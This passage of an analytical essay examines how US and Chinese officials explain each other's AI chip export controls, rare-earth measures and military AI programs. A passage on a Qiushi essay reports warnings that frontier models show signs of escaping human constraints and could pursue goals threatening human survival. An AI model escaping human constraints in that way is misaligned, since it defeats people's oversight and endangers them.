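Fear of backdoors fits this record worst, although Beijing might have thought that internet companies handled few secrets. The record doesn't show whether Beijing feared another ban or wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, because either motive would lead it to let in a limited number of chips. Reuters attributes the restrictions to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology, which is consistent with both motives.

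Refusing a better chip can be sensible if the supply may stop. Let *A* be the value of using American chips if the supply continues, *C* their value if Washington cuts it off after the buyer has come to rely on them, and *B* the value of using Chinese chips from the start. If the chance of a cutoff is *q*, the American chips are the better choice only if

(1 − *q*)*A* + *qC* > *B*, which means *q* < (*A* − *B*) / (*A* − *C*).

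Suppose a Chinese internet company values *A* at 100, *B* at 70 and *C* at 20. It should buy American chips if it thinks the chance of a cutoff is below 37.5 percent. The government also cares about what Chinese chipmakers learn from each order, so it might value *B* at 85, which lowers its threshold to about 19 percent. If both think the chance of a cutoff is 25 percent, the company will want the chips and Beijing will refuse them, without either making a mistake. These numbers are invented, but Washington had restricted chips designed for the Chinese market twice in 18 months.

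None of this rules out bias. Chinese officials might have overestimated *q* because they disliked the seller, and nobody outside the government knows what estimate they used. But Beijing gave up a great deal of computing power when its own companies were asking for it, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to complain about American policy.

Chinese explanations also risked becoming impossible to refute. Someone who sees chip restrictions as containment and chip sales as a way to make China dependent can't treat any American chip policy as friendly. American hawks can make the same mistake when they judge Beijing. In this case, though, there was good evidence for the unflattering explanation of the sales. Lutnick had openly said they were meant to make China dependent, and Reuters reports that the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen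 Huang.

Washington's offer was also a weak signal of goodwill. It earned the American government money and Washington could revoke it at any time, so a government that still wanted to contain China might have made the same offer. A long-term supply agreement with a penalty for breaking it would have been harder for Beijing to dismiss, though it would have worried Americans who feared helping the Chinese military.

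### The rule of November 2026

Those Americans soon had a new reason to worry: reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for its defense research, had procured several H200s despite the controls. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the reports on November 12, 2026, the spokesperson Mao Ning said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and criticized Washington for overstretching the idea of national security and suppressing Chinese institutions (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)). She discussed Washington's motives but not the university's. If the reports were accurate, the purchase was the kind of leak to military researchers that the controls were supposed to prevent.

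Four days later the Commerce Department issued its rule against remote access. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, until then, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The department cited a high risk of illegal diversion to China, but the rule is also meant to stop rentals that had been legal, by civilian companies and anyone working for the military.

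Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad. The commerce ministry made a similar complaint in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) and said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi. Neither Guo nor the ministry identified a promise that the rule had broken.

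Chinese officials had used almost the same words before. In June, when Washington moved to close what it called loopholes, a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). By calling national security a pretext, the spokesperson denied that Americans are really afraid.

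But standard phrases are poor evidence of what officials privately believe, and the commerce ministry was less hostile than its wording suggests. It threatened countermeasures only if Washington persisted, and it asked for talks. Beijing apparently thought the policy might still change, or at least wanted Washington to think so before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later.

### American plans and investment

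Chinese readers can find a bid for dominance stated openly in American AI strategy, whereas American officials had to exaggerate China's 2017 plan to find one there. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That November, Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI and government data, described a race for dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

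Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats this language as evidence of a lasting change. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, argues that Washington once saw AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a field of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. She reports that many in China believe Washington talks about security to hide an intention to contain Chinese development. She sees American suspicion of China as part of the same problem, which she calls a "trust deficit", and cites John Herz on the security dilemma.

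Xiao's explanation of why cooperation is so difficult may help explain the failed chip sales. She thinks Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while China tends to want trust before it cooperates. If so, Americans may offer a limited concession as a first step toward trust, and Beijing may turn it down because it doesn't yet trust Washington. She offers no data for this contrast, and many American hawks also want proof of good faith before they concede anything.

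In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that talk of a race leads policymakers to interpret even precautions as attacks. She adds that AI poses a distinct danger because a rival may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act. An official who already expects hostility would be especially likely to make that mistake.

American slogans, like Chinese ones, don't always reflect policy. The Trump administration wrote the Action Plan for voters and companies as well as foreign governments. A Chinese analyst who dismisses the phrase "commanding heights" in China's own plan as boilerplate should consider whether "dominance" is too. Still, a president's signed statement deserves more weight than an outsider's summary of a Chinese document.

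American policy terms are another source of confusion. In September 2026, when companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The November rule on remote access therefore uses the phrase "American super intelligence technology". A reader in Beijing who missed the order might think that Washington already had machines far more capable than people and was denying China access to them.

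### Stargate from two angles

Zhou Li, a Chinese commentator, gives two explanations of American data centers in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026), an essay for a Beijing reading society. He describes Stargate, a project announced in January 2025 with a target of $500 billion, as an attempt to consolidate America's competitive advantage. Elsewhere, he writes that computing centers are moving to places with plentiful energy, and lists Texas alongside the Nordic countries and the sites of a Chinese state program. Stargate's first large data center is in Texas, so Zhou attributes much the same construction to strategy when he writes about Washington and to plentiful energy when he writes about the industry.

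Both explanations could be true, since a company can choose a cheap site for a project that the president likes for strategic reasons. But Zhou also writes as if the American government were driving Stargate, although the companies planned to raise the money privately. American commentators made a similar mistake when they treated General Jamieson's estimate of China's AI spending as a government budget. Zhou and the American commentators each credited the rival state with money it didn't control, which made that state look richer and more purposeful.

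Zhou does not see Washington as entirely purposeful, though. He notes reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in the war with Iran, while the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, a leading American AI company, a supply-chain risk. He concludes that the American government has deep internal contradictions over who should control AI.

Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees more consistency in American policy. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, she believes that three successive administrations differed in emphasis but shared the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. Anyone who accepts this will expect a new president to change tactics but keep the goal, and so will give Washington little credit for loosening a rule. Cai also expects more pressure on Chinese models to backfire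 by turning a contest in which China chases America's closed models into one between rival open-source systems. She thinks Washington fears that outcome most.

Some Chinese writers focus on competition within the United States more than on its rivalry with China. After the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, Zhou Zhou (2026), in the newsletter *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, described the American debate over AI risk as a struggle between interest groups for the power to define what is dangerous. Zhou is cynical about American motives, but sees companies seeking an advantage over each other more than a national plan against China.

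The mirror image that Bronfenbrenner noticed in the Soviet Union appears clearly in an article published by China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries. Its writer says that China does not see itself as the strategic competitor the West imagines, and calls it "a defender of global AI security". Sullivan also described the United States as a defender in 2022, when he said it had to protect itself from a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership".

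### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing accuses "certain countries" of treating everything about AI as a security matter and turning it into a tool. Qing says they impose round after round of export controls, bypass the United Nations to form exclusive clubs, and ignore the needs of developing countries. Qing does not name the United States, but few readers would think of another country. The essay appeared online that morning, Beijing time, before the Commerce Department issued its new rule in Washington, so it was not a response to the rule.

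Qing argues that export controls have reduced trust between the major powers and made it harder for them to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. Qing does not suggest that anything China did might have contributed to the controls. Even so, the essay's account of the rivalry as a whole is situational. If distrust comes from particular policies, different policies could reduce it.

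Other parts of the essay leave more room for agreement. Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. No country could manage such a risk alone. Qing suggests building trust through practical projects, starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health monitoring.

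*Trump on superintelligence* (Jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects reactions to the essay. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called its warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and Qing does not call for slowing AI development. Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account of their meeting gave little more detail.

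The journal repeated its complaint despite the warmer mood. On November 27, a week after Trump's remark, Qiushi's website republished Qing's passage on export controls as a separate article. An American who read only that article would see the accusation but miss the full essay's argument for cooperating with the United States.

### How Beijing explains its own self-reliance

Chinese writers usually explain their country's effort to make its own chips as a response to outside pressure. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei wrote in Hongqi Wengao, another Party journal, that external pressure often stimulates innovation. In *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger*, Yang argues that a foreign blockade and enormous domestic demand could push China to find methods that need less computing power and electricity than the Western approach. Global Times makes the same case more cheerfully with the headline "Higher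 walls, stronger innovation".

Yang is more candid about China's weaknesses than the ministries are. He admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main software frameworks. He also blames China itself, because its engineers have been better at improving other people's inventions than at making fundamental ones. This passage would give little support to an American who believes China is confidently advancing toward supremacy in chips.

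Yet Yang wants China to go from following to leading, which goes beyond defense. Beijing also wanted domestic chips before the 2022 controls. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and basic materials within ten years. Chinese leaders may already have feared foreign pressure then, but they also wanted more of the profits and prestige of advanced industry.

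The controls probably changed the behavior of Chinese companies more than they changed the government's aims. As long as Nvidia's chips were better and reliably available, companies had little reason to put up with domestic ones for an industrial plan. Two bans gave them a commercial reason to use domestic chips, as Beijing had wanted all along. But many still wanted Nvidia's H200, so Beijing had to hold the chips back in Hong Kong instead of trusting companies to refuse them.

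## How did each side explain the export controls of autumn 2025?

Between September 29 and October 9, 2025, the United States and China each announced sweeping new export controls. Within days, officials on each side publicly explained both their own controls and the other side's, so their accounts of the same events can be compared.

### Two rules in ten days

The two countries had held trade talks in Madrid in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have said that Washington would keep its old technology restrictions but add no new ones, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the “50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule”*.

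On September 29 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then the Entity List had restricted only the companies it named, so a listed company could often buy American technology through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. The new rule extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by one or more listed companies, such as a firm owned 35 percent by one and 15 percent by another. Geopolitechs cites an estimate that the number of restricted companies would rise from about 3,400 to tens of thousands.

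Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, said the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was "closing the loopholes" by extending the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies (BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025)). According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), listed companies could keep creating foreign subsidiaries to evade the controls, and BIS had to spend time adding each one to the list. About an hour after the announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) called the rule "extremely egregious" and promised to respond.

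On October 9 the ministry announced several controls of its own, mostly on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and in making advanced chips. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) applied even to goods made outside China. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, parts containing them, or materials for coating chips if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. The ministry would generally refuse military buyers, and would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips and for research on AI "with potential military uses".

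The notice also copied American methods. It covered subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on China's control lists, a provision that the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described as mirroring the American rule. Geopolitechs noted that the notice's definitions of an advanced chip were almost identical to those in the American controls.

President Trump responded on October 10 by threatening an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and controls on exports of critical software. He also wrote that there seemed to be "no reason" to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea as planned. They met there anyway on October 30, and the Chinese commerce ministry announced an arrangement that negotiators had worked out in Kuala Lumpur (*China Rare Earth Restrictions of October 9 Implementation Suspended for One Year*). China suspended its October measure for a year, and the United States did the same with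 its September measure. The American suspension began on November 10, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

### What each side said about the other

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the Chinese controls a "global supply chain power grab" at a briefing with Bessent on October 15 (Rev's *Bessent and Greer on Economy*). Bessent separately suggested that Beijing might follow "some Leninist business model" in which hurting customers was a good idea (NTD's *China's Rare Earth Export Controls Aim to Damage Global Economy*). MOFCOM called the American reaction a "textbook 'double standard'". A few days later, the ministry accused Washington of "judging others by one's own standards" (Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025)).

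| Step | The actor's stated reason | The other side's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule, September 29 | Listed companies evade controls through subsidiaries (situational) | Washington abuses the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies (dispositional) |
| Chinese rare-earth controls, October 9 | Wars make military use of rare earths more dangerous (situational) | Beijing wants to control the world's supply chains (dispositional) and perhaps wants leverage in talks (mixed) |
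| US tariff threat, October 10 | China's hostile move calls for a response (situational) | Washington has a double standard and relies on threats (dispositional) |
| Suspensions of November 2025, extended in November 2026 | Negotiators agreed on them (situational) | The notices of the extensions do not discuss the other side's motives |

Leverage doesn't fit neatly under either label, because it is an aim that arises from the negotiations. Apart from that, the first three rows follow the pattern that attribution research predicts for unwelcome acts. Each government explained its own acts by circumstances and its rival's acts by character or aims.

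Trump applied the double standard in a single post, treating Chinese economic power as evidence of a plan and American economic power as something the country would use only if provoked. Mediaite's *Trump Slams ‘Hostile’ China in Marathon Rant* quotes him calling China's "Monopoly position" in some materials "a rather sinister and hostile move". He added that America had monopolies too, "much stronger and more far reaching than China's", but had never had a reason to use them until now.

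Officials also started their accounts at different points. The Chinese ministry counted 20 American measures in just over 20 days after the Madrid talks. It left out its own ban on exporting dual-use goods to three American organizations, announced on September 25, four days before the Affiliates Rule (MOFCOM 2025). Greer started with an agreement reached in Geneva earlier in the year, under which the United States would keep tariffs low and China would allow rare earth exports. "We have complied; they have not," he said, without mentioning the Affiliates Rule.

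They even disagreed about what the Chinese notice covered. Greer said that a company selling a Korean smartphone to Australia would need Beijing's approval. The ministry replied that its controls on foreign goods were strictly limited to magnets, related components, chip-coating materials and a few other items. Phones are not on the notice's list of controlled items, but the attached compliance form says that a finished product can also fall under the controls if Chinese rare earths make up more than 0.1 percent of its value. The form therefore gave Greer some basis for his more alarming interpretation.

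### How long had the measures been in preparation?

Chinese officials could hardly have written Notice 61 from scratch in response to the Affiliates Rule. The notice came out on the first day after an eight-day national holiday, so there was only one ordinary working day between the two announcements. By then the ministry had obtained the State Council's approval, listed the controlled materials and drawn up a compliance form. It also said it had thoroughly assessed the effect on supply chains and notified other governments beforehand.

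This evidence doesn't show that Beijing would have published the controls in October whatever Washington did. A government can keep a draft ready and release it when provoked. Officials could also have added the clause on subsidiaries at the last minute, since it is only part of a sentence. Or they might have borrowed it earlier from the US Treasury, which had long used a similar ownership test in its financial sanctions.

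BIS had also reportedly been working on its rule for months, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*. The docket number on the rule, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, begins with 250509. If those digits are a date, as the numbers on later BIS rules suggest, the agency had opened the file by May 9, 2025. The Chinese ministry pointed to Dutch court papers showing that American and Dutch officials had discussed the rule in advance. In those talks, it said, the Americans urged the Dutch to replace the Chinese chief executive of Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands.

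Greer considered the Chinese controls part of a "broader plan" and called Beijing's complaints about American measures a pretext. The controls' long preparation gives his claim some support, but a Chinese official could make the same argument about a rule that BIS had worked on since May. A state that fears being cut off has as much reason to prepare controls in advance as one that wants to dominate, so early drafting doesn't establish either side's motive.

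### Did they believe what they said?

The pattern in the table could come from sincere misreading, in which officials believe an explanation that gives too little weight to the rival's situation. It could also come from strategic rhetoric, in which they understand the rival's motives reasonably well but describe them in a way that helps their own side. Officials would say the same things in either case, so a listener can't tell which it is from their words alone.

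Officials' actions are more informative, and much of what they did looks like bargaining. Greer had threatened tariffs if the Chinese system went into effect, but he conceded that leverage "may be one element" of China's approach. When a reporter asked at the same briefing whether a delay would be enough, Bessent said that Washington might extend the tariff truce in return. He added that he was optimistic and believed China was open to discussion. Two weeks later, the two governments agreed to much the same trade.

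The deadlines left room for such a deal. The leaders were due to meet at the end of October, before Trump's tariff was to start on November 1 and most of the Chinese controls on foreign-made goods on December 1. Analysts saw the Chinese controls as an attempt to gain leverage from the start, according to WYSU's *Trump threatens 'massive' tariffs and cancelling meeting after China's rare earth curb* (2025). Cole McFaul, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought Trump was preparing for talks in the belief that China had overplayed its hand, while Beijing felt confident because it had won concessions in earlier rounds (Boak and Tang, *Trump claims China holding the world 'hostage' on rare earths*, 2025).

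American officials were also addressing audiences other than Beijing. Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent told Fox Business the dispute was "China versus the world", a description that could help win allied support. At the briefing he said it proved that the president needed emergency powers to impose tariffs, an issue the Supreme Court was about to consider. To reassure foreign customers, the Chinese ministry repeatedly told them that export controls were not export bans.

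The earlier accusations may still have been sincere, despite the deal. An official who believed that Beijing wanted to control the world's supply chains could still welcome a year's delay to find other suppliers, as Bessent urged allies to do. Greer may also have been right about the plan. China had built a dominant position in rare earths over many years, and a government can want long-term control as well as a better deal in the short term.

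Some evidence suggests that each government underestimated the alarm its own measure would cause, as the illusion of transparency would predict. Kessler presented the US rule as closing a loophole, although it would hit thousands of Chinese companies. The Chinese ministry was "certain" that its controls would have a very limited impact, although they required companies around the world to ask Beijing for permission. But both statements would also have made good public relations.

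Bessent's account of the magnet shipments is harder to explain as tactics alone. American carmakers had complained of a slowdown, and Chinese officials had told Washington that it was probably related to the holiday, which had just closed Chinese offices for eight days. Bessent took this as a sign that China "can't be trusted with the global supply chain". Later in the briefing, Greer said that an earlier Chinese licensing system had taken months to work because Beijing didn't have enough people to run it. Greer's explanation was situational, and a staff shortage would make a holiday backlog more plausible.

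Bargaining therefore explains the deadlines and the quick settlement better than bias does. But bias may have affected the bargaining by leading each side to underestimate how strongly the other would react to its measure, so both explanations can be partly right.

### Mixed messages

A third possibility is that one or both governments failed to coordinate internally. If Bessent did promise no new restrictions after Madrid, Beijing would naturally have seen the Affiliates Rule as a breach, even if the officials who wrote it didn't know about the promise. On the day the rule came out, Geopolitechs asked whether American agencies were working against each other.

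Complete ignorance of the rule is unlikely, because BIS wrote in it that it had consulted four other departments, including Bessent's. But Treasury staff may have approved the draft months before the Madrid talks, and it may be that nobody asked the secretary about the timing. Without the agencies' correspondence, outsiders can't tell whether the release was careless or deliberate. Beijing couldn't tell either in October 2025, and it treated the rule as American policy.

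Bessent offered a similar explanation for Chinese behavior. He said that Li Chenggang, a Chinese trade negotiator, had threatened "global chaos" over American port fees during a visit in August and had perhaps "gone rogue". The ministry denied this account and said that Li had conveyed China's serious concerns. Even if Bessent was right about Li, a rogue negotiator would not account for Notice 61, which the cabinet had approved. But the approval doesn't show how carefully China's leaders had considered the American reaction.

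The governments also contradict each other about whether China gave advance warning. The ministry says it notified Washington through a regular channel for discussing export controls. Greer told Fox News that "we were not notified", and that when Washington asked for a call, the Chinese side put it off (Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*). Both could be telling the truth if the message reached a junior office and went no further, or one of them could be lying. The message, if it exists, would largely settle the question, but neither government has published it.

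There is also no public record of exactly what Bessent promised in Madrid, when Chinese officials finished their draft, or what Trump and Xi privately thought of each other's motives. Their private views matter most for attribution bias, and officials' public statements are a poor substitute for them.

### When the suspensions ran out

On November 9, 2026, the day the American suspension was due to end, both governments announced two-month extensions, until January 10, 2027, while they negotiated a broader trade deal. China's extension covers rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold until the same date. China also extended its suspension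 of controls on 16 American organizations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributed this to the eighth round of trade talks.

About a week later, Washington issued its rule against remote access to advanced chips. As in September 2025, a new American restriction followed apparent progress in talks. This time a lack of coordination is a less likely explanation. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury had helped run the trade talks, so its officials presumably knew how the timing would look.

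Beijing threatened countermeasures, as it had in 2025, but its next major step on export controls was conciliatory. On November 24 it extended the suspension of another set of controls, on gallium, germanium, antimony and other materials, until January 27, 2027. A ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the state newspaper that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility" (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). Zhou thus attributed the concession to China's good character, whereas the Chinese side had attributed its restrictions to circumstances.

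An American hawk would probably say that Beijing held back from new controls because it wanted a trade deal, which is a plausible situational explanation. Beijing also had less need for them than in 2025, because it could let the old ones return in January.

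## How do the two militaries interpret each other's AI programs?

Officials know that an army's AI is for military use, which they can't assume of China Telecom's servers, but they still have to judge whether the army means to defend something or to take it. American and Chinese officials usually describe their own military AI programs as responses to something the other side did, so their accounts depend heavily on which event they start with.

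### From the Third Offset to Replicator

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then the US secretary of defense, announced a search for new military technology that became known as the Third Offset. In two earlier "offsets", the United States had made up for the Soviet Union's larger forces with nuclear weapons, and later with guided weapons and stealth aircraft. This time the Pentagon was counting on AI, autonomous machines and ways for soldiers to work with both. Hagel's reason was that Russia and China had been modernizing their forces while America fought in Iraq and Afghanistan. Chinese officers could have pointed to earlier American actions. Much of China's modernization followed from watching American guided weapons wreck the Iraqi army in 1991 and seeing Washington send two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan in 1996.

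Chinese military writers studied the Third Offset closely. In 2017, the analyst Elsa Kania wrote that they feared a widening technological gap and also learned from the American programs. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), see the United States as a "strong enemy" but also as "a role model for AI-development", according to The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*. An army that both fears and imitates a rival will often answer a new program with its own version, which the rival may then see as another challenge.

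CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 articles by Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics, published between 2020 and 2022. The articles describe obstacles to using AI, but also a unique opportunity to catch up with the United States or surpass it. An army that is behind can hardly plan to stop at exact equality, especially when it can't measure the other side's strength precisely. The word "surpass" therefore doesn't prove ambition, though an American reader could take it that way.

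The PLA is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" war, in which weapons, command and planning all use AI. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, describe this as the latest of three stages, after the adoption of modern machinery and then of computer networks. In 2019, each government gave the other's programs as a reason for its own. The Pentagon warned in its AI strategy that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. Five months later, in a defense white paper, the Chinese government presented intelligent warfare as a worldwide trend and accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority".

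In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and vessels within two years. She said they would overcome China's biggest advantage, its greater number of ships, missiles and people. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, Georgetown researchers noticed that some Chinese projects resemble Replicator and described a "cycle of iterative technological change" in which each country spurs the other on.

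The resemblance doesn't prove that China was responding to Replicator. Both militaries were also watching the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones destroyed expensive equipment, and may have drawn the same lesson separately. One of the Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues read was for software to translate Ukrainian documents quickly.

### The exchanges of 2026

In its December 2025 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon wrote that the PLA measures itself against the United States. China's foreign ministry replied that Washington wanted a pretext for keeping its military supremacy. Any army measures itself against the strongest opponent it might have to fight, as the Pentagon does when it calls China its "pacing threat".

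Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy on January 9, 2026. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, described the strategy's message as being that speed wins and that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) sums up the strategy's premise as "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins".

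If Chinese planners accept the same premise, each country's haste will give the other a reason to hurry, even if neither misjudges the other's motives. The worst outcome for each is to still be testing a system after its rival has fielded one, much as the worst outcome in Jervis's Stag Hunt is to cooperate when the other player does not. The Cipher Brief also argues that armies take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months in the best models gives little advantage in battle. By the same reasoning, a few more months of testing should put a military at little disadvantage.

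Two weeks after Hegseth signed the AI strategy, the Pentagon published its National Defense Strategy, in which it promised to deter China "through strength, not confrontation" and sought more contact between the two militaries. SpaceWar, a military news site, called the strategy's softer tone toward China and Russia a significant departure from past policy. The Chinese defense ministry acknowledged little of this. Its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, told the United States to stop hyping a "China military threat", according to Xinhua's *US urged to take objective, rational perception of China* (2026). He also said that any attempt to contain China was "doomed to fail", but that Beijing was willing to work with Washington.

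Jiang's reply could be an example of discounting a rival's goodwill, but the strategy also called for a strong defense along the First Island Chain. This line of islands runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and American forces there could block the Chinese navy's way to the open Pacific. A Chinese planner would probably give this call for defense more weight than the friendlier wording.

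In March, reporters learned that the Pentagon was talking to leading companies about AI tools that would automatically search China's power grids and other networks for flaws to exploit in a war. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position called this "a response to what's coming out of China". Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure and "pre-positioning" itself there since before AI existed (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026)). Two years earlier, American agencies had used the same word to accuse Chinese hackers of hiding in American infrastructure. Both accusations may be accurate, in which case each side leaves out its own actions when it describes itself as responding to the other.

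Jiang discussed American military AI again on March 11, when a reporter asked about its use in operations against Venezuela and Iran and about the Pentagon's demand that companies allow unrestricted military use. In Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he objects to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and to using a lead in AI to pursue absolute military dominance.

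### A command created with other wars in mind

On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the armed forces. This time American officials did not say they were responding to China. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting, and drew his main lesson from Ukraine. The Pentagon release reprinted in *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) mentions thousands of robotic systems already delivered to the Middle East for the war with Iran.

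The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and creating a new combatant command requires legislation. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Vincent describes a one-page memo dated November 30 that calls for naming a commander by January 7 and beginning operations by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

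Jervis argued that governments overestimate how often others' actions are aimed at them. A Chinese analyst who assumed that Washington had created the command because of China could be making this mistake. The analyst would still have to plan for the command, because drones that work in the Middle East could be sent to the Pacific. Hegseth also made the charge of seeking dominance easy to repeat when he said in the same speech that the Pentagon had to look ahead "to achieve technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come". Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reported the announcement and a request for $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, without commenting on American motives.

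### What each military buys

Purchases are better evidence than speeches, and the PLA publishes many of its requests and contracts. For its 2021 study, CSET collected more than 66,000 Chinese procurement records from 2020 and analyzed 343 contracts for AI equipment. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* reports that the products included systems to identify undersea vehicles, track American ships and rehearse operations against Taiwan.

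The researchers put the PLA's spending on AI at between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year. They cited estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. It is fairer to count both American figures, since the PLA's AI purchases also included autonomous vehicles. The American total is then $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, and the United States is probably ahead. But an official who wants a larger budget might prefer to count only the Pentagon's AI spending, which makes China seem to spend about twice as much.

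A later CSET study compared the two armed forces directly, using contracts from April to November 2020:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI contracts found | 300 | 119 |
| Different suppliers | 249 | 102 |
| Share of contracts won by universities | 3% | 14% |

The two militaries had similar priorities, above all autonomous vehicles and intelligence collection and analysis. Neither seemed to be buying much AI for command and control, though the researchers warned that their methods might have missed it. The number of contracts doesn't show who bought more, because the two governments publish different kinds of records, and the pandemic disrupted purchasing that year.

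Chinese interest in command has since become easier to see. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found many for software to support commanders' decisions, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. They also found requests for a "deepfake" system to insert new faces into videos, and many for ways to find American submarines and counter American satellites. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers had no access to classified projects, which may be quite different.

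American and Chinese officials describe similar activities differently depending on whose they are:

| Activity | Description by the side doing it | Description by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| American software that helps select targets | It leaves people to judge when to use force | Algorithms decide who lives and dies |
| Chinese software that helps select targets | It gives "strong support to command and decision-making" | It finds an enemy's weak points so that the PLA can strike them |
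| American AI tools for probing Chinese networks | They respond to Chinese behavior | They continue a long record of attacks |

Probasco and colleagues are more even-handed than the officials. They compare the Chinese decision software to the Pentagon's Maven system and to Israeli and Ukrainian systems, and say that the PLA wants to speed up its decisions, as the American military does. They also admire the PLA's quick, small projects and want Washington to learn from them. However, their report shows how an analyst's assumptions can enter the data. Software that tracks fish migrations can also help track submarines, and the researchers write that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell which use a request is for. They assume a military or security purpose because the PLA made the request. That assumption is reasonable, but a military purpose does not necessarily mean preparation for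 war, since any military with ships needs weather forecasts for them.

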